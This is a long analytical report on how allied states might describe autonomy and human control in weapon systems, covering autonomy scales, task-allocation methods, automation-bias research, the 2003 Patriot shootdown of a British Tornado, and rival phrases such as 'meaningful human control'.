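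The comparison with cars is weak at the point of handover. A car that can't cope may be able to slow down and stop, but a missile in flight can't stop safely. A battery at level 3 would return control to its crew just when the attack had become too confusing for the software, perhaps with seconds left. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* draws on research showing that people who suddenly get control back are often surprised by what the machine has been doing, and that the better the automation normally works, the less able they are to take over when it fails.

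Sheridan objected to the driving levels. Canellas and Haga (2020) quote him as saying that he never meant levels of automation as "a prescription for designing automation". He named the American road-safety agency's categories for automated vehicles as a key example of levels that do not suit their context. According to Canellas and Haga, the mismatch affects communication as well as design. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the driving levels in messages between allies, where their only purpose would be to communicate.

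### Four weapons tested on the scales

The simplest scale has three levels: a human in, on or out of the loop. Bae and colleagues present it as a general scale but find it not specific enough for systems with varied technical parts. The table applies this scale and two of the numbered scales to four hard cases. The ranks are based on a literal reading of the scales and are not official.

| Weapon | Loop term | Sheridan and Verplank | NATO industry scale |
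|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's close-in gun in automatic mode | On the loop, if someone is watching | 6, or 7 if it fires before the crew can react | 2 |
| Harpy | Out of the loop after launch, if the crew cannot recall it | 7 to 10, depending on what it reports back | 2 or 3 |
| *Zaunkönig* homing torpedo | In the loop until launch, out of it afterwards | 1 for choosing the ship, 10 for steering | 2 |
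| Drone that locks on after its link is lost | In the loop if the operator had already marked the target, otherwise out | 1 to 5 if the operator had marked it, otherwise 10 | 2 or 3 |

Close-in guns such as the American Phalanx and the Dutch Goalkeeper are a ship's last defence against missiles. Engineers developed them in the 1970s without artificial intelligence. Schraagen explains that once a sailor switches on the automatic mode, the gun searches for, tracks and fires at anything that matches a profile, such as a certain speed and angle of approach, within limits set by operators. It will also destroy a friendly object that fits the profile. The crew supervises the gun and can physically disable it, so "on the loop" is a fair description, but it depends on the crew as much as on the gun. If the sailor at the console leaves, the gun becomes "out of the loop" even though its settings have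 not changed.

Schraagen disputes even the apparently clearest case, the Harpy. In his view, people also selected the Harpy's targets, because they programmed the features of the radars it attacks, just as they preset the features that ordinary guided missiles must match to their targets. He concludes that both weapons are ultimately under human control and differ in degree.

He is right that no weapon in the table sets its own goals. But his argument defines "in the loop" so broadly that the term no longer distinguishes one weapon from another. It also places the human decision at a time when nobody could know which radar would be switched on or what would be beside it. The crew that fired a *Zaunkönig* had found a particular ship, while the crew that launches a Harpy has only a description of the target. An ally whose radar is transmitting nearby has good reason to care about that difference.

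The *Zaunkönig* torpedo causes a different problem for the loop terms, because the right term changes during the attack. A human was in the loop when the crew chose the target ship, but after launch nobody could correct the torpedo if it turned towards the noise of another ship's propeller. Many modern torpedoes trail a wire through which the crew can steer them or call off the attack. Such a torpedo remains under supervision until the wire breaks, after which it behaves much like the *Zaunkönig*.

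A drone's level of autonomy can depend on when it loses its radio link. Jamming often cuts the link in the last part of the flight, so designers add software that can finish the attack without the operator. If the operator marked a truck on the screen before the link failed, the drone acts like a fire-and-forget missile. If the link failed earlier and the software picked the truck, no person selected that target. The two attacks could look identical from the ground, and the same hardware and software could produce both. An order that requires a "human in the loop" should therefore also specify whether a drone that loses its link before anyone has marked a target must turn back, crash somewhere harmless or carry on, because the term doesn't cover this.

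State A's battery at the port changes rank in a similar way when its crew turns a switch. In approval mode it is at Sheridan and Verplank's level 5, with a human in the loop, and in automatic mode it is at level 6, with a human on the loop. On the NATO industry scale it is at level 2 in both modes. State B could therefore receive an accurate "2" before and after the change and not learn that the battery had begun to fire without approval.

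### Why the Defense Science Board advised against levels

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, recommended that the department abandon levels of autonomy. War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* attributes the decision to confusion caused by writers repeatedly proposing levels that rarely agreed with one another. In its own explanation, which Atyabi and colleagues quote, the Board said it had reviewed many department-funded studies of levels of autonomy and concluded that they were "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process".

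One objection was that a single number combines different functions, which a system may not perform at the same level throughout a mission. For example, the battery at the port might track objects with no human involvement (level 10 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale), recommend an identity for each that an officer then confirms (level 5), and fire unless someone objects (level 6). State A could report the highest, lowest or average of these levels, but its partners would not know which task the number described. Other researchers had already separated the tasks by dividing automation into four stages, from gathering information to carrying out an action.

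The Board also objected that levels hide the context, because they direct attention to the computer when the result depends on how the computer and its operator work together. The right division of work can also vary between phases of a mission and between ranks in the chain of command. A commander may choose an area and a time without help from software, and a vehicle may then do everything else by itself. Level 6 carries a different risk on the open sea, where almost anything fast and low is a missile, than in a harbour full of ferries.

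Finally, a scale of levels can encourage developers to treat higher levels as better. The Board found that using levels as a roadmap for development had produced machines with specific functions instead of a resilient overall capability. Schraagen gives the example of a close-in gun. The ability to tell friend from foe would make the gun more intelligent but hardly more autonomous. The ability to switch itself on and attack without any human intervention would certainly make it more autonomous, but also less predictable and less trusted. For the same reason, he expects commanders to reject weapons that rewrite their own rules. That would rule out the top level of the NATO industry scale, which engineers using the scale as a roadmap might aim for.

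*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that a one-dimensional scale wrongly presents every gain in automation as a loss of human control, and that designers should aim for high levels of both automation and control. An unguided artillery shell has no automation, and nobody can influence it after it leaves the barrel. A drone that flies and tracks automatically, while a person can call off the attack until the last few seconds, has more automation and more human control. A single scale from "human" to "machine" cannot place both weapons sensibly. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, partly avoided this problem by writing five levels for weapons, ranked by what the person does.

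The Board proposed a framework that would show how designers divide the thinking between people and computers, how that division changes, and what trade-offs they make. The Pentagon's group for autonomy research still recommended this framework in a March 2015 briefing to industry (Bornstein, *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, 2015). The briefing is weak evidence that engineers had stopped using levels, and authors have continued to publish them. Human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the existing data on human performance can support design decisions in complex workplaces, or that levels help people run highly automated systems.

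Most of this criticism concerns design. "Level 6" is little help to an engineer who has to decide how a crew and a computer will share a screen. But a scale can still be good enough for a coalition officer, who only needs to know whether the battery will fire if nobody presses a button.

### What a coarse scale can still do

Speed is the strongest argument for a coarse scale. An officer can read out "no engagement above level 5 inside the harbour" in about three seconds, and a tired crew can remember it. Air-defence crews already use such a scale. Under *weapons free* they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly, under *weapons tight* only at what they have identified as hostile, and under *weapons hold* only in self-defence or on a specific order. Crews from different states use these three terms because they are short, although they leave out a great deal.

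Pittman reports that some researchers also support levels and consider them essential for comparing systems, while others think that discrete levels are meaningless at best and dangerous at worst. Whether levels are helpful depends largely on how they are used. A buyer who compares two drones by a single score may choose the wrong one, whereas a commander who forbids everything above a certain level only needs to be sure that it is the right cutoff.

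The harbour order works because it names one function, engagement, and distinguishes approval from veto, which is where the partners' rules differ. An order that forbade "level 3 autonomy" on the NATO industry scale would not make that distinction. It might ground a reconnaissance drone that plans its own route and leave the missile battery in automatic mode.

A single level on a coarse scale cannot express State C's rule, which sets a ceiling of level 6 for a drone and level 5 for a boat that may have people aboard. State C could add the class of target to the level, and it would probably also want to add the place, the hours and the length of the veto period. Each addition would make the order more precise but slower to read out.

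### Measuring autonomy and getting raters to agree

All these ranks depend on someone's judgement, and some researchers would rather calculate them. Pittman describes a formula that Meakin published in 2021. Its core subtracts the number of times a supervisor stepped in from the number of times the surroundings changed, then divides the result by the number of changes. If the surroundings change 20 times and the supervisor steps in 5 times, the machine handled 15 of the 20 changes, and the result is 0.75.

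The fraction is easy to calculate from a battery's logs, but it reflects only actual interventions, and a cautious ally such as State B wants to know whether the crew *could* have stepped in. Suppose that forty drones attack while the battery is in automatic mode, and an alert crew watches every engagement, agrees with each one and never touches the controls. The supervisor stepped in zero times, so the fraction is 1, the same as if the control room had been empty.

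Pittman objects that existing measures require knowledge of a system's goals and operating details, which an outsider who meets an unknown machine does not have. He therefore proposes to estimate autonomy from behaviour alone. The observer first needs a table of how a person would perform the action, such as the speed, duration and angle of a left turn in a car. The observer then writes the machine's actions as a sequence and calculates its edit distance from the human behaviour, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. A larger distance gives a higher score. Scores below 2 correspond to level 1, scores from 2.0 to 2.9 to level 2, and so on up to level 5. Pittman treats the result as a minimum, because an observer can't infer how much more the machine could do.

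Pittman presents this as a theoretical framework. One weakness is that a machine that imitates human drivers perfectly would have an edit distance of zero and be placed at level 1, while a clumsy person with a remote control could score much higher. A deeper problem for weapons is that behavior may not show whether a person decided to fire. A launcher that fires two seconds after a target appears may have a very quick officer or no officer at all. The method might help a force guess what an enemy's drone can do, but allies would learn more by asking each other.

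If ranks have to come from judgement, two people rating the same weapon should give it the same rank. A small exercise by Atyabi and colleagues suggests how hard this is. They imagined three underwater vehicles, one fully autonomous, one semi-autonomous and one human-operated, following the same route past obstacles and strong currents, and rated them on three scales. On a scale from the Draper Laboratory, an American research centre, all three vehicles scored the same, because it measures what a vehicle can do, not whether a person or a computer does it. On a scale from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which measures movement, energy use and self-protection, the human-operated vehicle scored highest, because the team had assumed a perfect communication link.

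Clough's chart separated the three vehicles best, but the ratings depended on how the team read the chart. The team gave the autonomous vehicle 9 for perception, 8 for decision-making and 6 for cooperation, since it had the abilities listed at those levels. They then noted that the chart reserves such high scores for groups of vehicles. A single vehicle could get at most 4, 5 and 5, which would put the autonomous vehicle very close to the semi-autonomous one. The two readings gave quite different ratings even though the vehicle was imaginary and the team knew every detail of it.

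This did not test agreement between raters, because the same people did all the rating. A proper test would give officers from several states the same weapon descriptions and have them assign levels separately. The simple percentage of matching ratings would overstate the scale's reliability, because people who guess also agree some of the time. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the chance agreement. If two officers agree on 35 of 50 descriptions, and chance alone would produce agreement on 20, kappa is (0.7 − 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4), or 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

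For a coalition, where on the scale officers disagree would matter more than how often they disagree. Two officers who differ over level 5 and level 6 disagree about whether the weapon will wait for an answer before it fires, while two who differ over level 8 and level 9 disagree only about a report that arrives after the shot.

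## Dividing the tasks of an attack between people and machines

Two officers can agree on everything the port battery does and still give it different levels, because one is thinking of the radar and the other of the launcher. Task allocation, the division of the steps of a job between people and machines, avoids this problem by describing each step separately. The result is a short list of who or what finds the target, identifies it, approves the attack, and guides the missile. The list takes longer to read out than a number, but it shows a partner which steps of the attack a person performs.

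### Fitts's list and why it proved too simple

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on how to divide the work of air traffic control. It contained a list, which still bears his name, of what each side did better:

- People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, drawing general conclusions from particular cases, and exercising judgement.
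- Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once.

A designer can use the list to assign each task in a job to people or machines. For the port battery, this produces a sensible first draft in which the computer tracks forty drones at once and an officer judges odd cases such as the boat.

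Some of the details are out of date. Fitts considered pattern recognition a human strength, but small drones now carry image-recognition software. On a clear day, this software may pick out a tank faster than a tired operator, but smoke or a decoy could reverse the result, so often neither is better in all conditions.

A more lasting objection is that automation changes the tasks people keep, rather than simply replacing human activity, as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) warned in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. An officer who plots tracks by hand knows how good each one is. Once a computer does the plotting, the officer has to watch for its rare mistakes, which people do badly. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate.

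The list also cannot settle questions of policy. State B's government would not drop its rule on approval just because a computer scored higher in a test.

### Four stages, each with its own degree of automation

Parasuraman and colleagues divided any job into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can do little or much of the work at each stage, and doing much at one does not require doing much at the next. The seven steps of an attack fit these stages fairly well. Finding and tracking acquire information, identifying analyses it, selecting and deciding choose an action, and firing carries it out. Assessing the result starts the cycle again.

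"More automation" means something different at each stage. When acquiring information, a basic system points a camera where the operator turns it, while an advanced one filters what the sensors detect and shows the operator only part of it. When analysing that information, a basic system displays an aircraft's speed and height, while an advanced one displays the word "hostile". For choosing an action, the paper keeps the ten levels that Sheridan had helped to write.

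The table compares two invented weapons at each of the four stages. One is a drone that its operator steers by video, and the other is the port battery in approval mode.

| Stage | Drone with a video link | Missile battery in approval mode |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Low: the operator steers the camera | High: the radar searches and tracks |
| Analysing it | Low: the operator works out what the object is | High: the computer labels each track |
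| Choosing an action | Low: the operator picks the target and orders the attack | Medium: the computer recommends a shot and an officer approves it |
| Carrying it out | High: the drone steers itself to the marked object | High: the missile guides itself |

Both weapons have a human in the loop, and both comply with an order that forbids engagement above level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. But the drone operator has seen the target before approving an attack, while the battery officer has seen only a symbol on a screen. If the computer has mislabelled an airliner, the screen may show the officer nothing that reveals the mistake. State B's rule permits both weapons, although B's ministers probably had something like the drone in mind when they wrote it.

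An officer could still send a profile by radio in four words, "high, high, medium, high". The officer would also have to say which phase of the attack it describes, because a missile with its own seeker acquires and analyses information again after launch, this time without human approval.

Engineers are now designing control screens around the same idea. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch applied research organisation TNO, describes how one operator might supervise several uncrewed boats on naval surveillance. The software gathers and interprets sensor data largely by itself, then ranks possible actions and displays the reasons for the ranking. It carries out routine manoeuvres, such as keeping the boats apart, without human approval. Actions that are critical to safety or could escalate a conflict need that approval. Planners set these modes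 before the mission and can lock a task in approval mode so that nobody can switch it to automatic at sea. State B would want to know whether State A's battery has such a lock.

The evidence for this design is thin. Two naval experts tried one version with low automation throughout and one with high automation throughout, in a scenario with rising time pressure, and had no clear preference. Two more experts then judged the mixed version and favoured different degrees of automation for different steps. Van Tuijn and colleagues warn that operators may lose track of which mode is on and may rely too much on the software's interpretation by the time they have to decide.

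Their wording could also mislead allies. In the mode they call "human-approved", the system acts after a person approves or after a visible countdown ends without a veto. They describe the person in this mode as "in the loop". On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this is level 6, where the system acts unless a person vetoes it in time. State B would say that no one approved a shot fired after the countdown. A task list that includes "officer approves" therefore has to specify what happens if the officer does nothing.

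### Who can do a task and who can check it

The four stages show who performs a task but not who could notice a mistake in it. Interdependence analysis, which Matthew Johnson and colleagues at a robotics institute in Florida developed for teams of people and robots, covers both. The analyst breaks the job into small tasks and lists what each requires, such as a view of the target or knowledge of friendly flight plans. The analyst then names a possible performer for each task and rates it as able to do the task alone, able to do it alone but with occasional failures, in need of help, or unable to do it. The analyst separately rates everyone else in the team as a supporter, based on whether their help would make the work faster, would make it more reliable, is essential, or is impossible to give.

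The most useful entries are those where the performer sometimes fails and a supporter could catch the failure. Designers then have to let the supporter see what the performer is doing, predict what it will do next and redirect it. A supervisor who can see a wrong label but has no button to correct it provides little protection against the error.

One task in the case of the small boat at the harbour mouth is to establish whether anyone is aboard. Neither State A's battery nor the officer beside the screen can do this, because the radar track gives only position, course and speed. State B might have a camera on the breakwater that could show a crew in 30 seconds. If the boat is 100 seconds away, there is time to look, but only if B's operator knows that A needs the picture and can send it. If each state filled in a table for its own equipment, neither table would show that B could do this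 task for A, because A's would list the task as one that nobody can do and B's would omit it.

The method requires 42 ratings for seven steps, three states and two modes, and more if the coalition divides "identify" into smaller tasks. Each rating depends on someone's judgement. To reduce the work, the coalition could limit the full analysis to the steps where a mistake would kill the wrong people.

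### Working agreements: when the division changes

The right division of tasks can change within minutes, so a working agreement settles in advance who does what and when that changes. It consists of software settings for the machine and instructions and training for the people. Air traffic controllers have long used similar documents, called letters of agreement, which set out where and how one control unit hands aircraft to the next. In 1990 the Los Angeles control centre had such a letter with the approach controllers at Tijuana, across the Mexican border.

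NATO has studied the wider problem through HFM-247, a working group of its Science and Technology Organization on human-autonomy teaming, in which people and software work on a shared task and adjust who does what as they go. Under NASA's model, which it reported to the group in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, automation should communicate in terms of goals and show the reasoning behind its recommendations and actions. Operators can then trust it when appropriate, distrust it when not, and focus their supervision on the functions that need it. This research does not bind member states or give them an agreed form for telling allies how tasks are divided between their crews and computers.

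An older Dutch design for warships comes closer to what such a form would contain. In *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, de Greef and Arciszewski divide the work by track, meaning each aircraft, ship or missile that the sensors follow. The crew or the computer has to classify each track, identify it, assess the threat and, if necessary, engage it. The crew can keep the engagement of one track and leave that of another to the computer. This makes it easy to write State C's separate rules for drones and boats, which would be hard to express as one setting for the whole battery.

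In their design the computer always forms its own view of every track, even while a person is working on the same one, and it stores the two views separately. Its authority has four grades:

- Under "advice", the operator can look up the computer's view.
- Under "consent", the computer also warns the operator when the two views differ.
- Under "veto", the computer acts and alerts the operator, who can intervene.
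- Under "system", the computer takes over the task entirely.

In this design, "consent" means a warning about a disagreement, but an ally might reasonably assume it means that the computer acts after a person agrees.

Work can move to the computer when the crew misses a deadline on a single track, for example when an aircraft is still unidentified as it comes within a set distance of the ship, or when the crew is overloaded. Overload is much harder to measure. A stressed officer's heart rate lags behind events, and a swamped officer may not find time to press a button that asks for help. De Greef and Arciszewski therefore estimate the load partly from the number and type of tracks on the screen.

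A rough rule for the port would use the same information. The officer can keep up as long as *n* × *c* is no more than *T*, where *n* is the number of targets waiting, *c* is the number of seconds each check takes and *T* is the number of seconds left before impact. With the port's ten-second checks, the limit is 12 targets. State A could write into its working agreement that when a thirteenth drone is waiting, the battery switches to automatic fire at drones and the partners' command posts receive a message, and that the battery returns to approval mode when the queue is clear.

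State B would not sign this, because it removes approval on the nights when there is most to approve. B could instead ask that the computer take over other work when the officer is under pressure, such as sorting the queue by urgency and bringing up the right camera picture. If this cut each check to six seconds, the officer could handle 20 drones. The other 20 would still get through unless B paid for a second officer and a second screen.

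### How people perform when the machine does more

The two agreements also differ in how well the crew would cope if the computer went wrong. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues of 18 experiments on people working with automation, in fields such as flying and process control. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A condition counted as more automated if the machine did more within a stage or also took over a later stage.

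For each experiment the researchers calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 if performance always rises with automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no relation. In routine work, performance rose with automation (an average of 0.51 over 16 experiments). When the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, they performed worse the more the machine had been doing (−0.34 over nine experiments). People's awareness of the situation also tended to decline with automation (an average of −0.29), but only five of the eleven experiments that measured it found a loss, and two found a gain.

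The trade-off looked steepest at the boundary between analysing information and choosing an action. In six experiments that compared automation on either side of that boundary, tau was 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. For a weapon, this would support letting the computer find and label targets while a person chooses among them.

The figure of −0.90 should be treated with caution, however, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same group in Berlin. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), one of the two, had participants supervise a simulated life-support system. The averages also indicate the consistency of an effect rather than its size, since most of the original papers did not report effect sizes. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

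Jamieson and Skraaning consider the selection of the 18 studies reasonable. They doubt that such data should be used for design because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and they would rather derive design principles from observations in realistic settings. For a coalition, that would mean exercises in which crews from several states use the actual consoles and someone feeds in false tracks.

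These experiments also differ from an attack in how the automation fails. In the meta-analysis, the automation stopped completely and people had to take over. In an attack, a computer can label a friendly aircraft "missile" and keep running, with nothing on the screen to show the crew that it has failed.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes a simulated flying experiment that compared manual control, full automation and partial automation. In the partial version, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot kept the final decision on weapon release.

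Tracking error was highest under manual control. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation, and the paper concludes that pilots should keep control of weapon release. The result supports State B's rule, but a pilot who responds quickly may still not notice that the computer picked the wrong target.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested that ability more directly in two experiments published in 2024. Participants in a simulated drone mission judged from brief, ambiguous images whether people were enemy fighters or civilians, and decided whether to kill them. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, participants reversed both their identification and their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell considerably. The participants were not trained crews, and the task was deliberately uncertain. But they had answered before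 the robot gave its opinion, so keeping human and machine views separate, as in the Dutch naval design, may not be enough to protect a decision.

### The loss of a British Tornado to an American Patriot in 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, two British Tornado aircraft were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A missile from a US Army Patriot battery hit the second, ZG710, as it descended through about 18,000 feet. The pilot and navigator died instantly. The following account comes mainly from the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

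The battery's main job was to protect ground troops from Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its computer sorted objects by flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an electronic friend-or-foe signal. The descending Tornado met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and a symbol on the crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. The criteria were very broad because they covered many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

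The crew had about a minute to decide. They sent the friend-or-foe signal, received no reply and launched in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it had concentrated on generic threats instead of false alarms.

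The crew also had little to check the symbol against. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and did not see the wider picture of the airspace. The board believed that with this picture they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose identification equipment was not working. The inquiry calls this isolation "autonomous" operation. Here the word describes a unit cut off from its headquarters, not a machine that selects targets. An allied officer who read only the heading could easily misunderstand it.

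| Task | Who performed it | What could have served as a check | State of the check that night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and track | Radar and computer | Air picture from battalion headquarters | Missing |
| Identify | Computer, using broad criteria | Encrypted friend-or-foe reply (Mode 4) | Battery's equipment worked, aircraft did not reply |
| Identify | Computer, using broad criteria | Unencrypted reply used by all coalition aircraft (Mode 1) | Codes not loaded in the battery |
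| Decide | Crew | Waiting for the flight path to change | About a minute, and training to fire early |

The Tornado failed to reply because of a fault, most likely in the power supply. Ground staff had tested the encrypted mode before the engines started and found it working, and the navigator had checked the switches. Some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit, so the crew could not know to follow the procedures for an aircraft without identification. There is no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any signal during the mission. A British missile unit at the base, which regularly checked departing aircraft, logged no fault. The board counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, though having them might not have saved the aircraft if the fault had cut power to the entire set.

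Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the aircraft while following its self-defence rules. He called this the immediate cause but said that no single cause was to blame. The US Defense Science Board also reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. In a summary published in 2005, it said that the system's operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators were trained to trust the software, and it called for more operator involvement and control.

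A written allocation that recorded only who performs each task would have reassured British planners, because it would have correctly shown that a person decides on every launch. A column for checks could have shown them that the battery relied on a computer's label and that, with the headquarters picture missing, the main protection for a British aircraft was a reply from its own equipment. They might then have routed returning aircraft away from the battery, since the published route took no account of where the Patriots were or how far their missiles reached. They might also have tested each aircraft's reply after take-off, as the head of RAF Strike Command recommended after the inquiry. But someone would have had to update the allocation when the communications equipment failed to arrive, or it would have listed checks that the battery did not have.

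Even an accurate sheet would not have revealed the fault in the Tornado, because nobody knew of it. The entry "computer identifies" would not have shown that the criteria were too broad unless the Americans had also listed the criteria, and an enemy could use that list to disguise a missile. The crew's habits are harder still to record in a table. "Crew decides" applies both to an officer who questions the symbol and to one who has learned to trust it, and the difference matters to allied pilots flying past the battery.

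On 2 April, eleven days after the loss of the Tornado, two Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18C returning to its carrier and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). White and the Patriot crews served the same country, so shared nationality did not make up for the missing checks either.

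## What "human control" means and how it can be stated

The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 made the decision to launch themselves, but had little time or information. A useful description of human control has to distinguish such a crew from one with plenty of time, good information and reason to doubt what the screen showed.

### Why control is not the opposite of autonomy

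Human control is people's ability to make informed choices in time to influence what a system does and prevent unwanted effects. A system can gain autonomy without reducing human control, and having a person in the loop does not guarantee that control.

Suppose that State A wants to destroy an enemy radar on an island off the port. A patrol has confirmed that the island has no other radar and no people. State A launches a munition like the Harpy, which nobody can recall. Its software keeps it above the island, and if it has not struck the radar within 20 minutes, it disarms itself and falls into the sea. The munition selects its target without human input, but the radar is the only target available. The officers who planned the attack have therefore kept close control of its effects, although nobody can influence the munition after launch.

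Suppose an officer in a windowless cabin approves a missile shot every ten seconds. The officer sees a symbol for each target but no camera picture, and cannot ask why the computer chose that symbol. A human is in the loop, and the system is at Sheridan and Verplank's level 5. Yet the battery would destroy almost the same objects if the officer approved every shot without looking at the screen.

This is nominal control, in which a person has a place in the system but too little time, understanding or power to affect what it does. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of the British defence ministry's laboratory, describes it as an illusion of control that may exist mainly to satisfy a policy. The paper connects it with Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone". The officer in the cabin would absorb the blame for a wrong shot, much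 as the front of a car crumples to absorb the force of a crash.

A partner will find it difficult to detect nominal control from documents. A government under pressure also has a reason to accept it, because adding a person to a control room is easier than giving that person a camera and another 20 seconds to decide.

### What the rival phrases require

Boardman and McNeish list some of the terms in use, which combine one of five adjectives, such as "meaningful" or "sufficient", with "human" and one of nine nouns, such as "control", "judgment" or "involvement". This gives 45 possible phrases, but only a few have mattered much in diplomacy.

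*Meaningful human control* is the best-known phrase, popularised by the British campaign group Article 36. Its distinctive requirement is that the control make a real difference, which rules out the officer in the cabin. In a 2015 primer on the phrase, Horowitz and Scharre proposed three conditions. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, weapon and context to judge whether the attack is lawful; and the weapon has been properly designed and tested and its operators properly trained. Critics reply that the phrase is ambiguous and has no agreed theory, which makes it awkward as a legal rule.

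The American phrase, *appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force*, requires a person to think about the attack but does not require that anyone be able to change it afterwards. The island munition meets this standard because officers considered the target, the place and the time before launch. Someone who demands *meaningful control* might still object that nobody could call it back. Judgement is also a mental process, so a coalition partner can inspect little except the information and time the person had.

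Britain's *context-appropriate human involvement* adds a requirement about when people must be involved. Its 2022 policy opposes systems without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle", so people must take part in design, testing and training as well as in the attack. But "involvement" is the weakest of the nouns, because it covers even an engineer who tested the software two years earlier. An ally would get more help from the policy's call for a "clear and consistent articulation of the means by which human control is exercised", including the limits of that control. This comes close to committing Britain to write a description, though the policy does not commit it to sharing that description with allies.

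In Geneva, the group of governmental experts that discusses autonomous weapons under the CCW (the GGE on LAWS) turned to the phrase *context-appropriate human judgement and control*. The phrase, which appears in the group's draft of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (2025), requires both a person who thinks about the attack and some means of putting that person's decision into effect. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, it was one of two themes that received particular attention in the group's 2025 meetings.

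Some military researchers dislike the word "control". In *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues argue that the word assumes machines with little autonomy and officers who micromanage them. They prefer *meaningful human command*, modelled on mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. Its distinctive requirement is that the machine must act within a stated intent.

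The idea suits a commander with 50 drones, who cannot steer each one. But mission command depends on trust and shared understanding, and Hepworth and colleagues rate several of its principles as only partly applicable to machines. They also quote a finding that Western forces apply mission command in considerably different ways, so a coalition that adopted the new phrase would inherit those differences. Their complaint about "control" does have a practical basis, because the word already has a fixed meaning in *operational control* and *tactical control*, where it describes a commander's authority over units. "State A keeps control of the battery" could therefore mean that A's officers command it, or that A's crew can stop it from firing.

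### Six dimensions of control, applied to the port battery

NATO's research groups have tried to break human control into parts that an engineer can design and test. An exploratory team identified six dimensions, and a later task group, HFM-330, added a working description. In paraphrase, people have control if they can make informed choices early enough to influence an AI-based system to bring about an effect they want or prevent one they don't, now or later.

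An earlier NATO paper described control only as a way to get the best operational results. The newer description also covers prevention, which State B cares about most. B needs to know that A's crew can stop the battery from sinking a ferry, as well as make it fire effectively.

The table applies the six dimensions to State A's battery in automatic mode on the night the small boat approaches the harbour. The battery and its functions are invented.

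| Dimension | The battery's crew that night | How State A could state it |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Can allow the shot, cancel it or switch to approval mode, but cannot fire a warning shot | A list of options |
| Ability to influence the system | Can set target types and a firing sector in advance, and can cancel a shot until launch | A list of functions, with the last moment at which each works |
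| Time | Has 25 seconds between the symbol's appearance and the launch | A number |
| Understanding of the situation | Sees position, course and speed, but not whether anyone is aboard | A list of what the screen shows, and a test score |
| Understanding of the system | Knows which mode is on, but not why the computer labelled the boat hostile | A test score, and judgement |
| Ability to predict the system | Expects it to fire at small, fast objects, but is unsure about unusual ones | A test score for familiar cases, judgement for the rest |

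Time is the easiest dimension to state as a number, but the time available needs to be stated alongside the time each check takes. If the crew has 25 seconds and pressing the cancel button takes one, it has time for two of the port's ten-second checks before it has to cancel the last shot, but not for three. State B would learn more from "time to check two targets at once" than from "25 seconds", but an enemy who saw the same statement would learn that the crew couldn't check three at once.

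Tests can measure a crew's understanding. An instructor can pause a simulation, blank the screens and ask the crew what is where, or ask before each engagement what the battery will do next. A crew that predicts 38 of 40 engagements correctly scores 95 per cent. However, the score applies only to the situations in the test. If all 40 were missile attacks, State B could not infer from the score how well the crew would predict the battery's behaviour on the first night with fishing boats, so it would also need to see the list of scenarios.

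No test can establish how much human control is enough. HFM-330 drafted sample requirements for buyers of military AI, and Boardman and McNeish reproduce them with the critical words in square brackets. One requires a system to give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation and the system, predict what it will do, decide and act. Each project is supposed to replace the bracketed words with a measurable value and a test. If an engineer measures that the crew has 25 seconds, a government still has to decide whether that is acceptable.

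States A, B and C in a coalition do not need to fill the brackets with the same value, because they can share a measurement and each set their own threshold. For example, A can report the measured 25 seconds, and B can then decide not to release radar tracks to any weapon whose crew has less than 30 seconds.

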